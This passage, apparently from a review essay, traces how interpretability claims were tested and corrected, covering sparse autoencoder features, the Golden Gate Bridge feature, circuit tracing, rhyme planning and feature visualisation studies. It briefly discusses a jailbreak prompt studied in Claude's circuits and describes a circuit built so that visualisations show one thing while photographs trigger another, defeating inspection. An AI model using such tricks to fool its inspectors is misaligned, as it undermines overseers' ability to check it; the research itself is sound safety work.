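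Nanda then compared the rare features with one another using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For 97.5 percent of the rare features, the encoder vector, which determines when a feature fires, had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the cluster's average. A single input activated 95 percent of the rare features at once. Their decoder vectors, however, pointed in widely different directions.

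A second autoencoder, trained on the same model from a different random start, produced a rare cluster with almost the same direction (the averages had a similarity of 0.96). When Nanda forced an autoencoder to avoid that direction, a rare cluster formed around a new one. He couldn't work out what either direction meant. Contrary to the appendix, his comment printed with the article took the agreement between random starts as a sign of something true about the model, "not just an autoencoder artifact".

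A reader of Nanda's longer write-up suggested that the features were still dying. If a feature is pushed only to fire as rarely as possible, its best encoder direction is one that keeps it silent on nearly all the data. That direction depends on the data, so every dying feature should approach it wherever it starts. If training rules it out, the features can settle on another direction that does nearly as well. The reader drew on a remark in the original appendix that longer training killed off more of the rare features, and on a plot of those features' statistics. The reader then made a similar plot for the autoencoder Nanda had released. It matched the original in one respect, but Nanda's rare features lacked the unusually large negative biases of Anthropic's.

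In Anthropic's February 2024 update, Adly Templeton, Joshua Batson and Tom Henighan came to much the same conclusion and identified the shared direction. It consisted almost entirely of weights on the few neurons in the language model that are only weakly active on any text. Their explanation goes like this:

1. A new feature fails to find a useful decoder direction. Whenever it fires, it makes the reconstruction worse and incurs the penalty on active features.
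2. Training therefore pushes its activation down. This lowers the feature's bias and drives its weights on ordinary neurons towards zero.
3. The autoencoder subtracts a fixed list of numbers from its input before encoding it. Suppose it subtracts 0.1 from a neuron that is almost always at zero. The encoder then sees −0.1 on nearly every input.
4. A positive weight on that neuron therefore always lowers the feature's activation. With a weight of 1 on each of 50 such neurons, the total is −5, which works like an extra negative bias.
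5. Training pushes every failing feature towards these same weights, so their encoder vectors line up. Nothing similar happens to the decoder vectors, which stay close to random.

Step 4 may also explain the reader's odd result, since an ordinary bias is less necessary for a feature whose weights already provide a negative one. Successful features have similar weights on the weak neurons, but they also have large weights on other neurons.

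Nanda was partly right. The direction recurs because the weak neurons exist in the language model, but the features themselves are failures of training, as suspected in the appendix. The February account corrected the interpretation of a puzzling result without changing the main claim. It also explained the wasted capacity, the practical problem that had led to methods such as ghost grads. The reader's hypothesis predicts that rare features get steadily rarer, but Nanda found that his became more common after about 1.6 billion tokens of training, and the February account does not explain this either.

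Researchers often treat a feature as more credible if it turns up again in a second run, but these features recurred across random starts and were still useless. Bricken and colleagues had tested their best features more strictly by looking for counterparts in a second language model trained from a different random start and checking that their features affected the output in a sensible way.

### The Golden Gate Bridge histogram

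In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, using dictionaries of up to 34 million features. The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest natural activation, the model identified itself as the bridge.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" tried to establish two claims about each of four example features. The first, called specificity, was that "when the feature is active, the relevant concept is reliably present in the context." The second was that changing the feature changes the model's behaviour in a relevant way.

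To measure specificity, they took about 1,000 pieces of text on which a feature was active and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each matched the feature's description. A score of 3 meant the feature cleanly identified the text, and 0 meant it was completely irrelevant to the text. They plotted a histogram of activation strengths that showed how often each score occurred at each strength. For the bridge feature, the strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, but most activations were weak, and many of those got low scores.

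The article appeared on 21 May 2024. Two days later, Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, called such features "leaky" and estimated from the plots that one could trust them only above about 0.3 to 0.4 of the activation scale, a level that only a small fraction of activations reached. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, online by 6 June, made the same point with an annotated copy of the histogram. Its author, who had worked on sparse autoencoders, estimated by eye that the name "Golden Gate Bridge" fitted fewer than 10 percent of the feature's activations. Anthropic's own rating for a median piece of text that activated the feature was "irrelevant". The author compared the name to calling water "the drowning liquid".

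Templeton and colleagues had already conceded much of this. Directly after the histograms, they wrote that the features become less specific as activations weaken, and gave several possible reasons. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence, or the feature might respond weakly to related things, such as other San Francisco landmarks. The autoencoder might have separated the features badly, or the description might be slightly wrong. They were "not too concerned", because they expected very weak activations to mean little and the strongest ones to affect the model's behaviour most. They also found that setting weak activations to zero could improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse.

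Nobody replied on Anthropic's behalf in either discussion, but other readers responded. One argued that a fair measure would weight each activation by its strength. Suppose 10 of every 100 activations concern the bridge and have strength 10, while the other 90 have strength 1. The bridge then accounts for 10 percent of the activations but 100/190, or 53 percent, of the total strength. Bricken and colleagues had plotted activations weighted this way in 2023 for a feature that responds to Arabic script. The same reader still thought weak activations mattered, since other parts of the network may use them in ways nobody has interpreted. Joseph Bloom, replying to Burget, added that the leakiness might come from the network itself rather than a fault in the autoencoder.

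Whether a feature's weak activations matter depends on how the feature is used. Making the model describe itself as a bridge requires only the strong activations. But *Comments* gives the example of engineers who want to shut a system down whenever its "code error" feature fires. A low threshold would produce many false alarms, and a high one would miss real errors. This seems a good reason not to dismiss the weak activations.

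The critics narrowed the claim about specificity. It was worded to cover every activation of the feature, but the histogram shows that it holds only for strong ones. The problem may be worse for other features, because Templeton and colleagues chose these four for their straightforward interpretations. However, they also found that randomly chosen features were more specific than neurons.

This is the clearest case so far in which critics used a published figure as evidence against the article's own text. They needed no code, model weights or new experiment, and the first of them took only two days. But they relied on the researchers' decision to plot the full range of activations. The article's list of the strongest examples would not, on its own, have given readers a reason to object. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues had criticised their own earlier work for relying too much on such examples.

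The article's interactive feature browser was less helpful. It groups example texts into evenly spaced ranges of activation strength. If the upper half of the scale contains only 2 percent of a feature's activations, those activations can still fill half the display, so the feature looks more specific than it is. *Comments* suggested fixing this by printing the share of activations in each range.

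### Two weaker objections to the same article

*Comments* also checked whether a larger dictionary finds the same features as a smaller one. Of 22 safety-related features that Templeton and colleagues listed from their dictionary of one million, only 7 had a recognisable counterpart in the list from the dictionary of 34 million. The lists were probably just examples, so this is weak evidence that the larger dictionary lacks the other 15. One reader was 80 percent confident that a search of the larger dictionary, which only Anthropic could run, would turn up at least some of them. Templeton and colleagues gave firmer evidence of missing features in their own article, where they reported that Claude could name every London borough but that they had found features for only about 60 percent of them.

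*Comments* also objected to the claim by Templeton and colleagues that most features have no strongly correlated neuron. They based this on the finding that for 82 percent of features, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. *Comments* simulated unrelated random data and never got a correlation above 0.02, so 0.3 seemed enormous by comparison.

The simulation is right about pure noise. With 100,000 tokens and 240,000 independent neurons, the highest correlation due to chance should be about 0.015. But real features and neurons respond to the same text, so they will often be correlated without representing the same thing, as with a feature for Arabic and a neuron for foreign languages in general. A correlation of 0.3 also means the neuron accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in the feature (0.3² = 0.09). The researchers had meant that the correlations were too weak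 for the neuron to replace the feature, which can be true even when they are far above chance.

### Circuit tracing on a known mechanism

In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method uses a *cross-layer transcoder*, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but, instead of reconstructing activations, predicts the outputs of the layers that process each position in the text separately. Each of its features can contribute to the predictions for its own layer and all later ones. Researchers then draw an *attribution graph*, which shows how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. The graph also has "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

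In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire tried the method on a mechanism that other researchers had already worked out by hand. Goodfire gave GPT-2 Small, an old, open language model, the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which the model should continue with a number above 11. Michael Hanna and two colleagues had found in 2023 that some of the model's neurons raise the probability of later years and lower that of earlier ones, depending on the year in the prompt.

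Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features and wrote its own code to build the graph. It selected the features with the strongest influence on the ten most likely answers, then tried about 100 starting years to see which answers each feature promoted.

The method found relevant features without the laborious experiments of 2023. But the feature with the most influence on the answer "18" promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711. A third, also fairly influential, promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Another, unexpected feature promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it fires just before the second half of a contrast, as in "pros and cons".

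Goodfire considered the replication a success, though with a "less clean" result than the original analysis. That seems slightly generous, because the known mechanism compares the answer with the starting year, and some of the strongest features barely did so. Many narrow features could make the comparison together, each covering a few starting years, as Goodfire suggested for one feature. Such a collection would look more like a lookup table than the neurons found in 2023. Goodfire also chose its features from a single prompt and noted that averaging over several might give a cleaner circuit.

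Some of these features reminded Goodfire of those Anthropic had described in Claude's circuits for adding two-digit numbers. But GPT-2 was comparing years rather than adding, so the resemblance does not test the arithmetic claim.

### A refusal that the method could not explain

Anthropic's researchers soon found a case that did not fit one of their own explanations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they had studied a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to answer a harmful request. They concluded that Claude refused a request about a dangerous object only once it recognised that the user wanted to make one, rather than as soon as it recognised the object.

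In the April 2025 update, Brian Chen and Jack Lindsey described a similar prompt, with spaces between the letters of the object's name, that had failed as a jailbreak. They had meant to use it as a baseline for the successful jailbreak. Claude refused even though the prompt's graph contained no features specifically about making the object. They wrote that this "appears to contradict" their published explanation.

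Chen and Lindsey tested the graph by changing the verb from "make" to "detect". If Claude was ignoring the verb, it should also refuse the harmless question, and it did. Spelling out the name made Claude more likely to refuse, but they could not say why, because the graph mostly led back to error nodes. The published account may still be right for the prompts in the article, but it is too narrow to explain every refusal of this kind.

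Chen and Lindsey also admitted that some of the published displays were misleading. Readers who checked every feature in the graphs could find a few that seemed to be about making the object, contrary to the researchers' argument. Each display showed the texts that activated a feature most, but these came from an open dataset with too little variety. The researchers had labelled the features using a different, internal dataset. When they wrote more varied prompts, one of the features that had seemed to be about making the object responded just as strongly to a username and to a question about slang.

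Careful readers could use the bridge feature's figure to correct the text, but here a careful reader who trusted the display would have made a mistake. Only someone who could run Claude's features on new text could have discovered it. Clear displays help people check a claim only if the underlying data are good enough.

### Does a language model plan its rhymes?

Outsiders have tested one claim from the circuit-tracing articles in some detail. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a second line ending in "like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline, the character that separates the two lines. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote a line ending in "a powerful habit". They then replaced the planned word with "green" at each position in the prompt, and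 only the replacement at the newline had any effect. In a sample of 25 poems, inserting a planned word at the newline made Claude end the line with that word 70 percent of the time.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) uses the rabbit example to distinguish planning from improvisation, in which the model writes the line and looks for a rhyme only when it gets to the end. A model counts as planning only if it represents the future word early and that representation influences the words leading up to it.

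Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, objected that the original evidence consisted of a few persuasive examples from a closed model, which nobody outside Anthropic could reproduce. They used a much simpler method, called *steering*, on 23 open models. They averaged a model's activations over 85 lines that rhyme with, say, "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added a multiple of the difference at one position in a new poem. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, instead used *patching*, which replaces the activation at one position with the activation from a poem with a different rhyme. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, stayed closer to the original method by using open transcoders, with patching as a final check.

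| Study | Models | Effect of changing the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters | Pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70 billion parameters | New rhyme 63% of the time in Gemma 3 27B (95% interval 48–78%), near zero in the rest |
| Jacopin | Four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters | New rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 with no change |

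The newline is important in some models, but in most, the last word of the first line had the effect instead. Model size seems to matter within the Gemma family, but it can't be the whole explanation, because changing the newline did almost nothing in a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui found that in Gemma 3 27B, the influence moves from the last word to the newline around layer 30, and that five attention heads account for most of that shift.

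They also found that a simple probe could read the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model of every family. In some of these models, changing the newline made no difference, so those models weren't using the information from that position. A researcher with only the probe would have concluded that all these models plan at the newline.

Changing the last word of the first line gives weaker evidence of planning. If a program makes the model treat "sick" as "pain", the second line should end in a rhyme for "pain" even if the model improvises. Better evidence would be a change in the middle of the second line that prepares for the new rhyme.

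Studies disagree on whether models plan rhymes in advance. Maar and colleagues took second lines that models had written, removed the first line and the last word, and asked the models to fill in the missing word. If a model had built the line "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to lead up to "trick", it should tend to choose that word again even without the first line. All 23 models returned to the original rhyme more often than chance, at similar rates for steered lines. They concluded that even models with one billion parameters plan.

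Hanna and Ameisen were more sceptical in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026). They tested five Qwen-3 models on the openings of 985 couplets, weakening the features for the original rhyme and strengthening those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with a normal success rate of about 60 percent. But when Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, it was just as likely to find that rhyme after the original line as after the line it had written under steering, so the steered line was little help in reaching the new rhyme.

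Part of the disagreement comes from differences between the tests. Maar and colleagues asked whether a line leads to its rhyme more often than chance, which is an easy test to pass, while Hanna and Ameisen asked whether it leads there better than a line written for another rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen did find planning over shorter distances. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", the largest model they tested wrote "an" because it was about to write "accountant". Their paper is not an entirely independent check, because Ameisen works at Anthropic and co-wrote both 2025 articles.

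None of these results refutes the original claim, which was about Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues had found planned words in only about half of their poems and had acknowledged that the model might not always plan. Jacopin described the negative result as "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". He noted that the open transcoders were far smaller and that a search for features that directly promote a rhyming word could miss a plan stored in another form.

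### Random controls and simpler methods

In the small models Jacopin tested, replacing the planned word worked only at the last position before the rhyme, whereas in Claude it worked only at the newline. A reviewer of an earlier draft pointed out that the small-model result might have nothing to do with rhyming, since a feature inserted just before the rhyme has the most direct route to the output. Jacopin therefore inserted randomly chosen features as a control. In one model, each of the ten random features also had its largest effect on the words it promotes at that position, though the effect was much smaller than that of the real rhyme feature. A spike at a single position is therefore not, by itself, evidence of planning. The stronger evidence in the original figure is that the spike came several words before the rhyme.

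Random controls matter for sparse autoencoders too. An autoencoder learns from activations, which reflect the text as well as the network, so it might find interpretable features in a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues had tested for this in 2023 by shuffling the numbers in each of their model's weight matrices and training an autoencoder on the result. Many of the autoencoder's features responded to a single token, such as "file", and others to arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code. The researchers could not make sense of the second group and concluded that training had given the real model a richer structure.

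They judged this by eye and invited readers to look for themselves. Single-token features are easy to interpret, so a method that scores features only by what activates them could rate a shuffled network somewhat too highly. Their stronger argument was that the autoencoder has no information about what the model does with a feature afterwards. If a feature that fires on Arabic script also makes Arabic script more likely in the output, the text alone can't explain the match.

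Jacopin ran a similar control on the rhyme experiment. In a trained Gemma model, the intervention made the target word about 10 million times more likely. The largest increase was 3.5-fold with random weights and 99-fold with shuffled weights. The effect therefore depends on what the model has learned, but the control doesn't show whether an autoencoder trained on a random network would produce convincing features.

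The poetry studies also provide a simple baseline, because Maar and colleagues, and Ma and Rui, located the influence of the rhyme without training a dictionary. When Ma and Rui replaced patching with steering, they got the same result for the largest model in each family. A transcoder therefore seems unnecessary for finding where a model stores its rhyme. However, Lindsey and colleagues had used a transcoder to find that "rabbit" and "habit" were both active, which is how the others knew what to look for.

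Anthropic's researchers had often assumed that features active on a large share of tokens, the opposite extreme from the rare cluster, were noise. In the April 2025 update, Chen and Batson examined the ten most active features in their transcoder and found plausible interpretations for six, many of them related to grammar or punctuation. They later added a note thanking Nanda for pointing out two papers on such features in sparse autoencoders. In one, Sun and colleagues had compared several training runs and found that the very active features filled the same region of activation space each time, although the individual directions often differed.

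The clarity of the original articles probably helped prompt the tests of the poems result. Jacopin chose the newline figure because it makes a definite prediction about one position, which anyone with a suitable model can test. Maar and colleagues gave nearly the opposite reason, and designed their study around what outsiders could not check. The random-feature control came from a reviewer of Jacopin's own paper. Although the original figure was clear, it did not give the intervention strength, which anyone repeating the experiment would need. Jacopin had to try eight strengths, and the best one varied from 1 to 25 depending on the model and transcoder.

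## Experiments that tested feature visualisations years later

Distill published its main article on feature visualisation, *Feature Visualization* by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, on 7 November 2017. Nearly three years passed before anyone published a test of whether the article's images help people predict what a network will do, whereas a reader disputed the Golden Gate Bridge histogram within two days.

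### How the images come about

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert studied InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Most of their images show what activates a *channel*, a unit that detects one pattern at every position in the picture. The program starts from random noise and takes 2,560 small steps to raise the channel's activation.

Optimising an image only to excite a channel fills it with fine noise that looks meaningless, much like the changes in an adversarial example. The article has two main remedies. Before each step, the program randomly shifts the image by up to 16 pixels, resizes it by up to 5 percent and rotates it by up to 5 degrees. Speckles that excite the channel only in one exact position then stop helping, while a curve or an eye still excites it. The program also adjusts broad and fine patterns in the image instead of individual pixels, which slows the growth of fine noise.

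The recognisable shapes in feature visualisations depend partly on restrictions that people chose. "Feature Visualization" acknowledges that weak restrictions leave noise, while strong ones give realistic images in which it may be unclear what came from the network and what came from the restriction.

"Feature Visualization" argued for optimising images instead of just looking at the photographs that activate a channel most, because optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". Dogs' eyes, for example, nearly always appear in dogs' faces, so photographs can't easily show which of the two a channel responds to. An optimised image with eyes and no face would seem to show that the channel responds to eyes.

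They did not claim that one image shows everything a channel responds to. One of their examples looked like the top of a dog's head, but when they generated several different images, they found that the channel responded mostly to fur, and also to a spoon of similar colour and texture. They noted that photographs can show a channel's whole range of responses, whereas optimisation usually gives one extreme. They also wrote that feature visualisation alone would never give "a completely satisfactory understanding". The announcement on Google's blog, Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), was less careful and said the method could show what every neuron in the network detects.

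### Synthetic images against photographs

The first direct test came from a group in Tübingen that included vision scientists. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict a channel's response. (A CNN is a convolutional neural network, such as InceptionV1.) Participants saw nine reference images that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, they thought would activate the channel strongly. The reference images were either photographs or synthetic images made by the 2017 method.

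Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82 percent of the time with synthetic references and 92 percent of the time with photographs, where guessing would give 50 percent. They were also more confident and nearly four seconds faster with photographs. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised that people did better with them.

A second experiment, with 23 people, produced the same ranking. People who knew about such networks did no better than people who didn't. Borowski and colleagues also tested an old suspicion that published visualisations are unusually good. Accuracy was slightly higher for channels picked out in the 2017 article as easy to interpret than for random channels, but the difference was not significant, so the article's examples were probably not misleading in that way.

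One could object that the test favours photographs, because the new images are also photographs and people may match them by general appearance. Borowski and colleagues replied that the purpose of such explanations is to show how a network treats ordinary images. The test is a fair measure of what people can learn from the images about how a channel responds to photographs, though it would be a poor measure of how the channel responds to arbitrary patterns.

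This experiment had not tested the claim that synthetic images isolate causes, and reviewers and audiences asked the group about it. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) reasoned that anyone who knows what causes a response should be able to predict how it changes when part of the image is covered. They took photographs that strongly activated a channel and made two copies of each. They placed a plain square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

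The study involved 323 crowdworkers and two of the researchers. With no reference images, people were right 60 percent of the time, because it is often easy to guess which part of a photograph matters. Synthetic images raised this to 67 percent. Accuracy was about the same with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. Always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered would have given 63 percent. The two researchers, who knew the task thoroughly, did only slightly better than the crowdworkers.

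| Task | Participants | No references | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs, 18 references | 10 | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, second experiment | 23 in total | not tested | 72% | 91% |
| Choose between two photographs, one reference | 23 in total | not tested | about 65% | 73% |
| Choose between two covered copies, nine references | 50 per condition | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

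The experiment doesn't support the claim that synthetic images are better at showing causes, but the test was coarse. The square was 90 pixels wide and covered about a sixth of an image at the network's usual input size. A square that large can hide a dog's eye and much of its face together, so the test can't separate their effects. The margins of error were three to five points, so the experiment could also have missed a small advantage.

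### Ordinary responses and a flaw in the test

The photographs in the first experiments came from the extremes of each channel's range. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, collected more than 130,000 responses on nine networks and found that photographs were more helpful than synthetic images for every network. For two of the networks, they then made the choice slightly harder by taking the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile of activations instead of the very top, and made a similar change at the bottom. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images and dropped sharply with photographs, so both kinds of reference are much better guides to a unit's extreme responses than to its ordinary ones.

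Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) later found a problem with the task itself. In a control experiment in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, they replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the unit. People should then have been guessing, but they were right 60.0 percent of the time for one network and 53.6 percent for another. Apparently they could rule out the wrong photograph because it resembled the weakly activating references, which were still on the screen.

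This makes the raw accuracies hard to compare between networks, and some of the 92 percent in the first experiment may come from the same shortcut. But the shortcut can't explain the whole advantage of photographs, because participants also did better with them in the second experiment when they saw a single strongly activating image and no weak ones.

### A network built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, asked whether a visualisation could be completely wrong about a unit. They built a unit, A, that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation shows a doughnut. It uses an existing feather unit F, an existing doughnut unit D, and a small added classifier E, which outputs 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic image. With a large constant k, the circuit amounts to this:

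B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Suppose k is 1,000, D is 3 and F is 8. For a photograph, E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F, which is 8. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D, which is 3. A program that optimises an image to excite A therefore optimises it only for the doughnut unit. The classifier can easily tell these images from photographs, because the optimisation starts from noise and never produces anything that looks like a photograph.

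The researchers added such circuits to the whole last layer of InceptionV1, which let them replace every unit's visualisation with another unit's or with a picture of the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A second method, which needed no classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of another network nearly the same visualisation. It used extra units that stay inactive for photographs but respond to synthetic images, which usually cause much stronger activations.

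Nobody had tampered with the network in the Distill article, so these tricks don't show that its images are wrong. They do show that an inspector should not rely on visualisations to check a network supplied by someone with something to hide. They also expose a gap in the argument about causes, because an optimised image causes the unit to fire, but the same pattern may not be what makes it fire in photographs.

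To see whether ordinary networks have a similar problem, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations that different images produce in each layer of the unaltered InceptionV1. They set the scale so that two photographs of the same class, such as two cats, score 1, and photographs of different classes score 0. If a "cat" visualisation works like a photograph of a cat, it should score close to 1. Visualisations scored about 0 in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

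They concluded that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is broader than their evidence, since this check covered only units in the last layer, each of which stands for a whole class. A curve detector sits a few layers from the input and responds to something much simpler. Participants in the earlier experiments also predicted responses to photographs well above chance, so feature visualisations must carry some information about those responses.

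### What the highest point of a function can tell

In the last, mathematical part of the paper, Geirhos and colleagues treated a unit as a function f and generously assumed that visualisation finds the exact images that maximise and minimise f, along with both values. They asked how well anyone could then predict f for a new image.

Take a function of just two pixels, each between 0 and 1. Both of these functions are lowest when the pixels are (0, 0) and highest when they are (1, 1):

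f = 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂

g = 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂

The functions f and g would have identical visualisations, but f is 0.9 and g is 0.1 on the image (1, 0). Someone with only the visualisations couldn't tell f from g, so the sensible guess for the value on that image would be 0.5, which ignores what the visualisations show.

Geirhos and colleagues proved that this problem is general. A guess halfway between a function's lowest and highest values is never wrong by more than half the range. For neural networks and several other broad classes of function, no method of reading visualisations can guarantee a smaller error. Unless a function in these classes is constant, no method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether a new image's value is closer to the top or the bottom of the range. Among the classes they studied, exact prediction was guaranteed only for constant functions and for straight lines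 with a single input.

These are worst-case results. A network trained on photographs is not an arbitrary function, and its visualisations could be informative most of the time without contradicting the theorem. The theorem also applies to the photographs that activate a unit most and least, if those are the true extremes. Photographs have a practical advantage, though, because researchers can also examine those that produce moderate responses, as the 2017 article had already noted.

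Geirhos and colleagues still recommended visualisations for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming those hypotheses. They advised researchers to combine visualisations with other evidence.

### Newer images and newer tests

*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a repeat of the covered-square experiment with 174 participants and MACO, a newer method meant to produce better synthetic images. The type of visualisation significantly affected how often participants chose correctly. However, the units came from the output layer, where each already has a known class, so the result provides little evidence about hidden units, which people most need help understanding.

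In a study of 58 people, *VITAL* (2025) found that images from another new method were easier to understand than MACO's. For hidden neurons, participants judged how well each synthetic image matched photographs that strongly activated the neuron. The study thus used photographs as the standard, whereas the 2017 article had presented optimisation as a way to improve on them. A footnote in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes optimised images as less effective than the most strongly activating images, and less interpretable in transformers.

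Colin and colleagues replaced the two-photograph choice with tasks that are harder to solve by elimination. Participants clicked on the part of a new photograph where they thought a feature would be active, or described the feature in words. The analysis covered 377 people and six networks. Everyone saw a synthetic image, nine photographs and heatmaps together, so the results can't show how much the synthetic image helped.

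The experiments show that a feeling of understanding is a poor guide to actual understanding. Descriptions of DINOv2's features came with the highest average confidence of the six networks, yet people were worst at locating its features. They scored 71 on a scale where chance is 50, compared with 86 for the best network. If the same is true of readers of explanatory articles, they may not check a picture that seems clear.

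### The evidence for curve detectors

The strongest defence of the Distill articles is that their authors did not rely on visualisations alone. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons detect curves:

1. Images optimised to excite the neurons show curves.
2. The photographs that excite them most contain curves at the expected angle.
3. They respond to drawn curves, but not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners.
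4. When a photograph rotates, one detector gradually stops responding and the next one starts.
5. The weights from earlier layers form a recognisable method of detecting curves.
6. Later neurons use them to detect things that contain curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. Neurons with weights set by hand, following the same method, behave much like the originals.

The experiments on visualisation affect only the first argument. Olah and colleagues wrote that visualisation establishes a causal link because everything in the image was added to make the neuron fire more. The feather and doughnut circuit shows that this claim is too strong for photographs. But the circuit would have failed several of the other tests, since the second would have turned up feathers and the fifth would have revealed the odd wiring.

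*Curve Detectors* had also raised the main doubt, which was whether extreme images represent a neuron's normal behaviour. It answered that there is no substitute for looking at the neuron's responses to real photographs. Cammarata labelled more than 800 of these by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. Strong activations nearly always went with curves, but weak activations were far more common. When the researchers weighted activations by strength, as a reader later suggested for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, clear and imperfect curves made up 55 percent of the total. They attributed much of the rest to labelling errors and noisy images.

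The case is weaker for more complicated neurons. Olah and colleagues wrote that a visualisation and a set of strongly activating photographs were already "quite a strong argument" that one such neuron detects dogs' heads. They acknowledged that drawings and similar tests take much more work for neurons like this one. The 2023 results are a reason for caution here, because both kinds of evidence came from the extremes of a neuron's activation, and people who had seen either kind did much worse on less extreme photographs.

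The experiments therefore narrow the claim that synthetic images are especially good for learning what a unit responds to. They don't cast doubt on the existence of curve detectors or on the use of visualisations to suggest ideas. The experimenters also didn't test the other advantage claimed in 2017, that optimisation lets researchers explore how two neurons work together.

### Why the tests came so late

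The article was clear and came with its code, Lucid, and visualisations of every channel in the network. None of this would have exposed the problem, because no individual image was wrong. Anyone who ran the code would have produced similar images that did excite the chosen channels. The doubtful assumption was about what people learn from the images, and testing it required human participants.

These experiments may have come late because few interpretability researchers had been trained to run them or thought of them as their job. Cost is a less likely reason, since the first experiment needed only ten people. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues associated user studies with researchers from human-computer interaction, and preferred to treat interpretability as a natural science, in which researchers would ask whether statements about a network are true rather than whether a method is useful.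 If more of the critical commentary promised for the circuits thread had appeared, it might have brought in people with other research habits.

The sentence about causes and correlates was clear enough to give Zimmermann and colleagues a definite claim to test, and they designed the covered-square experiment around it. Distill's open Slack channel also helped. Borowski and colleagues thank Olah for clarifications he gave there, and the 2021 paper thanks Schubert for technical details.

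The mathematical objection, that a function's highest point reveals little about the rest of the function, is elementary and required no participants. Someone could have raised it the week the article appeared. Perhaps nobody did because the article had half conceded it in its remarks about extremes.

Researchers had raised general doubts about the method earlier. Borowski and colleagues trace the worry about hand-picked images to Nikolaus Kriegeskorte in 2015, two years before the article. In 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues found that highly selective units were not especially important to a network's performance, and warned that finding the best input for a single unit "may be misleading". They were questioning whether single units matter, and an image could describe a unit perfectly even if the network hardly needed it, so their paper may not count as a correction. If it does, the first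 correction came only months after the article.

The closest forerunner is *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, July 2020). Gale and colleagues showed more than 300 volunteers panels of synthetic images for units in an older network, AlexNet, and asked whether the images in each panel had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 percent of viewers said yes for 59 percent of the output units, but for fewer than 5 percent of the hidden units. Gale and colleagues made the images differently from Distill, and they told participants to answer no if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture, so a perfect visualisation of a curve detector would have counted as a failure. Borowski and colleagues published their test of Distill's own method three months later.

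## Correction times compared, and what reproducibility studies say about readability

McGrath's comment on phase changes appeared with the article whose claims it narrowed, whereas the experiments on feature visualisation came almost three years after the article they concerned. The table below orders these and the other main cases by correction time. For comparison with the web articles, it includes two conventional papers: the 2019 paper on adversarial examples, and *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* by Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI.

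### The cases in order

| Claim | Published | First public correction | Correction time | Who made it | Kind | What it relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The toy model's best weights always jump | 14 Sept 2022 | With the article | None | McGrath, invited | Narrowing | Algebra from the text |
| The Golden Gate Bridge feature is specific | 21 May 2024 | 23 May 2024 | 2 days | Burget, a reader | Narrowing | Published figure |
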